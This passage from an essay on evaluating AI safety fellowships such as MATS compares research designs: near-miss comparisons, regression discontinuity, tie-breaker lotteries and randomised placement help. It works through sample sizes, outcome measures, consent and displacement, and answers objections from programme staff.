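The table assumes a fair comparison group as large as the cohort. With 12 people in each group, a standard exact test would fail more than four times in ten to detect even a rise from 60% to 100%.

### Applicants who nearly got in

The cheapest study uses records from a past admissions round. Programme staff identify the people they admitted and the highest-ranked applicants they turned away, then look up what both groups are doing now.

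For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. If nobody on the list later got a place, comparing the two groups could reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points. Three rounds of that size could detect 12 points. Suppose that after 18 months 75% of the fellows and 65% of the waitlisted applicants work in AI safety. With one round, the estimated gap would be 10 points, with a plausible range from −4 to +24, so the programme might have no effect or a large one. One commenter on the audit feared that readers would take such a result as proof that the fellowship doesn't work. Publishing the whole range makes that mistake less likely.

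Selection will usually make the fellowship look more effective than it is, so a small gap between fellows and near-misses is more informative than a large one. If fellows do only slightly better despite being stronger applicants, the fellowship probably adds little beyond what the near-misses found elsewhere. Evaluators can reduce the bias by comparing only the lowest-ranked fellows with the highest-ranked rejected applicants, but this shrinks the sample.

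This kind of study is cheap by the field's standards. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced the careers of 101 participants without relying on a survey. Looking up the 183 people in the MATS example would take about 90 hours at half an hour each, and would cost less than $5,000 at $50 an hour. A comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* implies that adding one person to a MATS cohort costs $20,000 to $25,000.

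### A regression discontinuity across many programmes

Thomas-Walters would prefer a regression discontinuity, which accounts for the fact that applicants with better scores tend to do better anyway. But because admission depended entirely on score, it is hard to tell the effect of the fellowship from the effect of being a stronger applicant, so this design needs many more people. A lottery avoids this problem because winners and losers have similar scores.

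The economist David McKenzie gives a formula for the difference in the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*. If r is the correlation between score and admission, a regression discontinuity needs 1 ÷ (1 − r²) times as many people as a trial. When scores are evenly spread and the cutoff is in the middle, r is about 0.87, so the study needs

1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 times as many

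The figure is 2.75 for scores that follow a bell curve. Both figures apply only if outcomes rise with scores in a straight line. Analysts who doubt this exclude people far from the cutoff. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* found that studies that do this need 9 to 17 times as many people as a trial.

| People per group | Lottery | Regression discontinuity, using all scores | Regression discontinuity, dropping distant scores |
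|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from 60% to 75% | 150 | 600 | 1,350–2,550 |
| Rise from 60% to 70% | 350 | 1,400 | 3,150–5,950 |

No AI safety fellowship could do this alone. If each round contributed 30 people from each side of the cutoff, a study would need 20 rounds to reach 600 per group and 45 rounds to reach 1,350. The field has about 20 research fellowships, so even the most optimistic figure, 600 per group, would require a round from every one. Good data on applicants' earlier work can somewhat reduce the number of people needed. Peter Schochet's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) recommends measuring the outcome both before and after the programme, which for researchers might mean counting earlier safety papers.

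Programmes score applicants on different scales, so analysts pooling their data would have to measure each applicant's distance from their own programme's cutoff. Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, explain that pooling this way gives a weighted average of the effects at each cutoff. For a student loan scheme in Colombia, they estimated that students who just qualified were 12.5 percentage points more likely to enter higher education than those who just missed out, with a plausible range of about 1 to 22. A pooled study of fellowships could show whether they help borderline applicants on average, but not which fellowship helps most.

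Many programmes also use coarse scores, such as marks out of ten, so dozens of applicants tie. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2023) suggests treating everyone in a narrow band around the cutoff as if a lottery had decided who was admitted. This is simpler, but it requires the stronger assumption that a slightly higher score makes no difference to how people's careers turn out.

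The score must also decide who gets in. At MATS it mostly decides which applicants the mentors see, and the mentors then choose. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes a further 118 applicants who reached mentors by another route, 11% of whom mentors ranked. Scoring just above the cutoff therefore raises someone's chance of a place only a little. If it raises the chance by 20 percentage points, and attending raises the chance of a safety job by 15, the difference at the cutoff is only

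0.20 × 15 = 3 points

and the study needs about 25 times as many people as it would if the cutoff settled everything. In McKenzie's milder example, where the cutoff raises the chance of getting the programme by 60 points, a regression discontinuity needs 6,568 people to match a trial of 264.

A better cutoff for MATS is the point in each mentor's own list between the last applicant who got an offer and the first who didn't. Mentors working on interpretability gave more weight to maths and research skill, while those working on control gave more to software engineering and soft skills. Comparing applicants within one mentor's list avoids mixing these standards.

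Most of the expense would be in getting programmes to agree on definitions and share data, which a funder could arrange. Coefficient Giving, for example, is awarding about $13 million to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers (*Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*, 2026). It could ask these grantees to record the same outcomes for admitted and rejected applicants.

### A lottery near the cutoff

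A fellowship can run a lottery and still admit its favourite applicants. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, analyse a scheme that admits the top applicants, rejects the bottom ones and chooses among the rest by lottery. Economists used this scheme to study scholarships in Nebraska.

Suppose a fellowship has 120 places. It admits its 80 strongest applicants outright, then draws lots among the next 80 for the other 40 places. On average, 20 of the 40 winners will be people it would otherwise have rejected, so 100 of the 120 places go to the same people as they would without the lottery. After four rounds, there would be 160 winners and 160 losers, enough to detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of people with a given outcome.

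A programme could use a tie-breaker design, which randomises offers among applicants whom staff find hard to separate, to measure the effect of an offer on those applicants. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, calculate that a regression discontinuity needs about 2.8 times as many people as a tie-breaker design to estimate the effect at a given score equally well. Their calculation doesn't assume that outcomes follow a straight line.

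If stronger applicants gain more from the programme, a lottery reduces its total benefit, because some places go to people who gain less. In Owen and Varian's model, where half of all applicants get in, this loss grows with the square of the share of applicants in the lottery. Drawing lots among a fifth of applicants loses only 4% as much as drawing lots among all of them (0.2² = 0.04). If weaker applicants gain more, because they have fewer other routes into the field, the lottery increases the total benefit.

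One commenter on the audit thought it unfair that the best applicant could lose out by chance. Restricting the lottery to borderline applicants avoids this. Another commenter suggested explaining the rules in advance and giving applicants who lost the lottery a certificate saying they had qualified. That seems fair, but it would change what the trial measures. If employers valued the certificate, these applicants would get some of the fellowship's prestige, and the remaining difference between them and the fellows would come mostly from the fellowship's training, mentoring and contacts.

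### Testing one part of a fellowship

A programme that won't assign places at random could still randomise an extra service. For example, it could pick half its fellows at random and offer them placement help after the fellowship, such as a careers adviser who introduces them to employers. The trial would show whether placement help is worth adding, and staff can often act on that sooner than on a finding about the fellowship itself. It couldn't show whether the fellowship works, because everyone in the trial gets it.

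Fellows are already likely to get jobs, so suppose the help raises the share in safety work from 75% to 85%. The formula then gives about 250 people per group. MATS could offer 60 per group in each round, so it would need five rounds. Several programmes together could recruit all 500 people in a year, since that is about a quarter of those finishing fellowships in 2026. Spending four hours with each of the 250 fellows who get help would take an adviser 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

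Fellows who live and work together may share introductions they got through the help with fellows who weren't given it, which would make the help look less useful than it is. They may also compete for the same posts. If fellows who got help take posts that would otherwise have gone to those who didn't, the help would look more useful than it is.

### What should programmes record?

Thomas-Walters proposes full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publications as a secondary one. Counting from the decision gives admitted and rejected applicants the same amount of time. Some MATS fellows will barely have finished a funded extension by then, so an evaluator should record who pays for each person's work and check again after three years.

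Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to get people into safety work sooner, and Thomas-Walters replied that this could make a study easier, because the date of someone's first safety job is usually public. But an average time to first job has to leave out people who never get one. Counting the months each person spends in safety work over three years includes them. Someone who starts in month 6 and stays has 30 months, someone who starts in month 14 and stays has 22, and someone who never starts has none. The count is also lower for people who start but later leave.

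Evaluators who count publications should likewise exclude papers that come from programme projects and count only later work. Nearly every fellow works on a project that may become a paper, so counting those papers will give fellows more publications than the comparison group even if the programme has no lasting effect on their research.

Bootcamps may teach people things that don't show in a job title. To measure this, they could give participants and applicants who narrowly missed a place the same practical test a few months after the bootcamp, and pay both groups so that more of them turn up.

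Evaluators should start from the full list of applicants and search for each person, instead of starting from LinkedIn profiles as *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* did. Whoever decides whether a job counts as AI safety work shouldn't know which applicants were fellows. Because public profiles often list the fellowship, a colleague can first copy out the employer, job title and dates, leaving out any mention of the programme. Two people can then classify each job separately and publish how often they disagreed.

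### Registering the plan and asking for consent

A programme could analyse its old data privately and publish only a favourable result. One commenter pointed out that MATS could immediately use an AI model to run the study on its applicant data, then share the data only if MATS liked the result. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends publicly posting the definitions and planned analysis, with a date, before anyone sees the data.

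Advance registration is less convincing for old rounds, because outsiders can't check whether someone has already looked at the results. It would work well for MATS's summer 2026 round, because the results eighteen months after admission decisions won't be known until late 2027.

Past applicants gave their information only for an admission decision. Thomas-Walters says that before using it to study their careers, a programme needs either their new consent or a legitimate-interests assessment, which is a written case that its reason for using the data outweighs the intrusion. The programme should also replace names with codes and publish nothing about individuals.

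Asking for consent years later could bias the result, because people who stayed in AI safety may be more willing to agree. A checkbox on the application form avoids this, since applicants tick it before they know whether they got in. Programmes could base the wording on the example in NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2024). NRMP, which matches American doctors with training posts, tells applicants that it collects demographic data for research, that they can refuse, and that their answers will never affect their match.

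### Asking employers who else they would have hired

Even a lottery can miss displacement, so Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what the organisation would have done if that person had not applied. She found only one organisation that had come close to doing this. 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering.

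The answers could help correct a trial's result. Suppose a trial finds that a fellowship put 15 more people into safety jobs, and that for 60% of comparable hires the manager would otherwise have taken someone just as good. If those runners-up did not find other safety jobs, the field gained about

15 × 0.40 = 6 people

Managers may overstate how much better their hire was than the other finalists. Programmes could ask them to rate the finalists before making an offer, and check later whether the runner-up found another safety job. Programmes could also use the same survey to ask managers how much time the fellowship's screening had saved them.

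### Can a programme run a study if mentors choose the fellows?

Kidd objected that MATS can't assign fellows by lottery, because its mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows. He described the mentors as MATS's main client, and said that the best ones would only work with the strongest applicants. He argued that even a few weaker fellows could waste time that the field can't spare.

Thomas-Walters replied that a study of past rounds would not require mentors to do anything. This answers the practical objection, but mentors may have noticed strengths that the records don't show, in which case the estimate would still overstate MATS's effect.

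MATS could also run a lottery like the one in the Polish mentoring trial, where nearly all the mentors agreed to name two favourites and have one chosen at random. MATS has about 100 mentors per round. If half of them filled one place this way, three rounds would produce 150 pairs of candidates, and every mentor would still work with someone they had picked. MATS could exempt the mentors whose time it considers most valuable, but the result would then not apply to them.

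### Would the results come too late?

Kidd expects AI to match human abilities within a few years. He says that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, appear 6 to 18 months after the fellowship, which he considers a long wait. He also asked what a trial would change, and guessed it might mainly help people compare fellowships with other ways of spending money on AI safety.

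This is a good argument against relying on a new lottery, but it doesn't apply to a study of old rounds. Applicants from 2024 passed the 18-month mark long ago, so the only delay would be getting consent and looking people up. Commenters also thought a trial could help MATS improve, for instance by showing that the programme gets people more jobs but not better ones.

Kidd wondered whether a panel of experts could judge fellows' research at the end of the programme instead. This would be quick, but rejected applicants have no fellowship project to submit, so the panel could not compare the fellows' work with theirs. Another commenter was confident that the programmes work and wanted to spend the money on a good manager with a short-term target. But JTPA's short-term targets had almost no relation to how much the training helped people.

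The decisions at stake also involve large sums. Donors have already put $70 million into these programmes, by Thomas-Walters's estimate, and a $100,000 study would cost about 0.14% of that.

### What if most of the value comes from a few people?

A commenter who has worked with ML4Good said that it runs its camps mostly for the best three of 15 participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the last applicant admitted with the first one rejected would not show how a camp affects those three.

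Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to enter AI safety without help, so a programme may make more difference to those near the cutoff. She added that funders often decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, and a cutoff study is well suited to that decision. Her reply is persuasive about who enters the field, but weaker if a good mentor makes an excellent researcher outstanding or gets them started a year sooner.

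Differences between cutoffs can extend the evidence some way up the ranking. Suppose that one round admitted everyone who scored at least 70 and a later round, with the same scoring, everyone who scored at least 85. This could happen at a fellowship whose standards keep rising, as *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* says of MATS. The method that Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues used in Colombia has three steps, shown here with invented figures:

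- Both rounds rejected people who scored 69. Of these, 50% from the earlier round and 55% from the later one got safety jobs, a gap of five points.
- The later round also rejected people who scored 80, and 65% of them got safety jobs. If the five-point gap is the same at this score, 60% of the earlier applicants who scored 80 would have got safety jobs without the fellowship.
- The earlier round admitted its applicants who scored 80, and 72% of them got safety jobs. The effect on them is therefore 72 − 60 = 12 points.

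This method can't measure a programme's effect on the very best applicants, because they get in wherever the cutoff is. A lottery that included them still couldn't measure rare successes, because it would need too many people. If a fellowship doubled the share of people who found an important organisation from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group to detect the change. Evaluators would do better to examine how each founder came to start their organisation, and ask the co-founders and early funders whether it would have existed without the fellowship.

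### What if rejected applicants join another programme?

Many applicants rejected by one fellowship get help elsewhere or apply again. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges organisations to send rejection letters that point people to other opportunities and ways to build their skills. If the letters work, they will also help the rejected applicants who make up the comparison group.

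Suppose that any fellowship raises the chance of a safety job from 60% to 75%, and that 40% of near-misses join a different one. The share of near-misses with safety jobs is then

0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 75% = 66%

The measured effect falls from 15 points to nine, so the study needs about 400 people per group instead of 150. Nine points is the right estimate for a donor deciding whether to fund this fellowship while the others continue, but it is too low for one deciding whether the field should have fellowships at all.

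Evaluators should keep everyone in their original group and record every programme each person joins. This is easier if fellowships share data. Kairos is building a database, Talent Commons, of information about participants and job applicants who consent. Thomas-Walters thinks it would provide most of what a joint study needs. Fellowships could also randomly assign people who qualify for two of them to one or the other, as a commenter suggested. Nobody would lose a place, and the trial would show which fellowship helped more.
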